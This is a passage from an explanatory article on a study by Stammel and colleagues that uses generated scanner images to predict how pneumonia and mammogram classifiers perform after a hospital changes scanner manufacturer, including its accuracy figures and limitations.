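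They checked the method on adult PA X-rays from PadChest, taken on machines from two manufacturers. They trained 18 classifiers to recognise pneumonia, half on each manufacturer's images, and tested each on generated and real images from the other manufacturer. The real test images had the same proportions of pneumonia and age groups as those from the familiar manufacturer. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when patients with pneumonia receive the highest scores.

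Moving from one manufacturer to the other lowered the classifiers' performance, and moving in the opposite direction raised it. Estimates based on the generated images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall every time. When it fell, the estimates were off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 for the best of the simple image changes. When it rose, the error was 0.032, about the same as for blurring.

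Across all 18 classifiers, the predicted and real changes correlated at 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple method. But much of that correlation may come from the contrast between the two directions. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, was only 0.49. Of the 153 possible pairs of classifiers, 81 combine one from each direction. If the method ranked all of those correctly, it ranked just under half of the other 72 correctly, which is no better than chance. In that case, a hospital could use the method to identify which change of scanner is risky, but not which of several classifiers would perform best after the change.

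The method also worked on mammograms, where Stammel and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the change in performance in 96% of cases across three unfamiliar scanners. For one scanner, it greatly underestimated the loss in performance, so a hospital would still need local validation even after a reassuring result.

The method's main limitation is that the generator has to learn from images taken on the new scanner. These images don't need diagnoses, so a hospital could ask the manufacturer or another hospital for them, but it can't use the method to prepare for a scanner without them. A hospital could also use the generated images to test a detector, since they come close to showing the same patient on two machines, but Stammel and colleagues tested only diagnostic classifiers.
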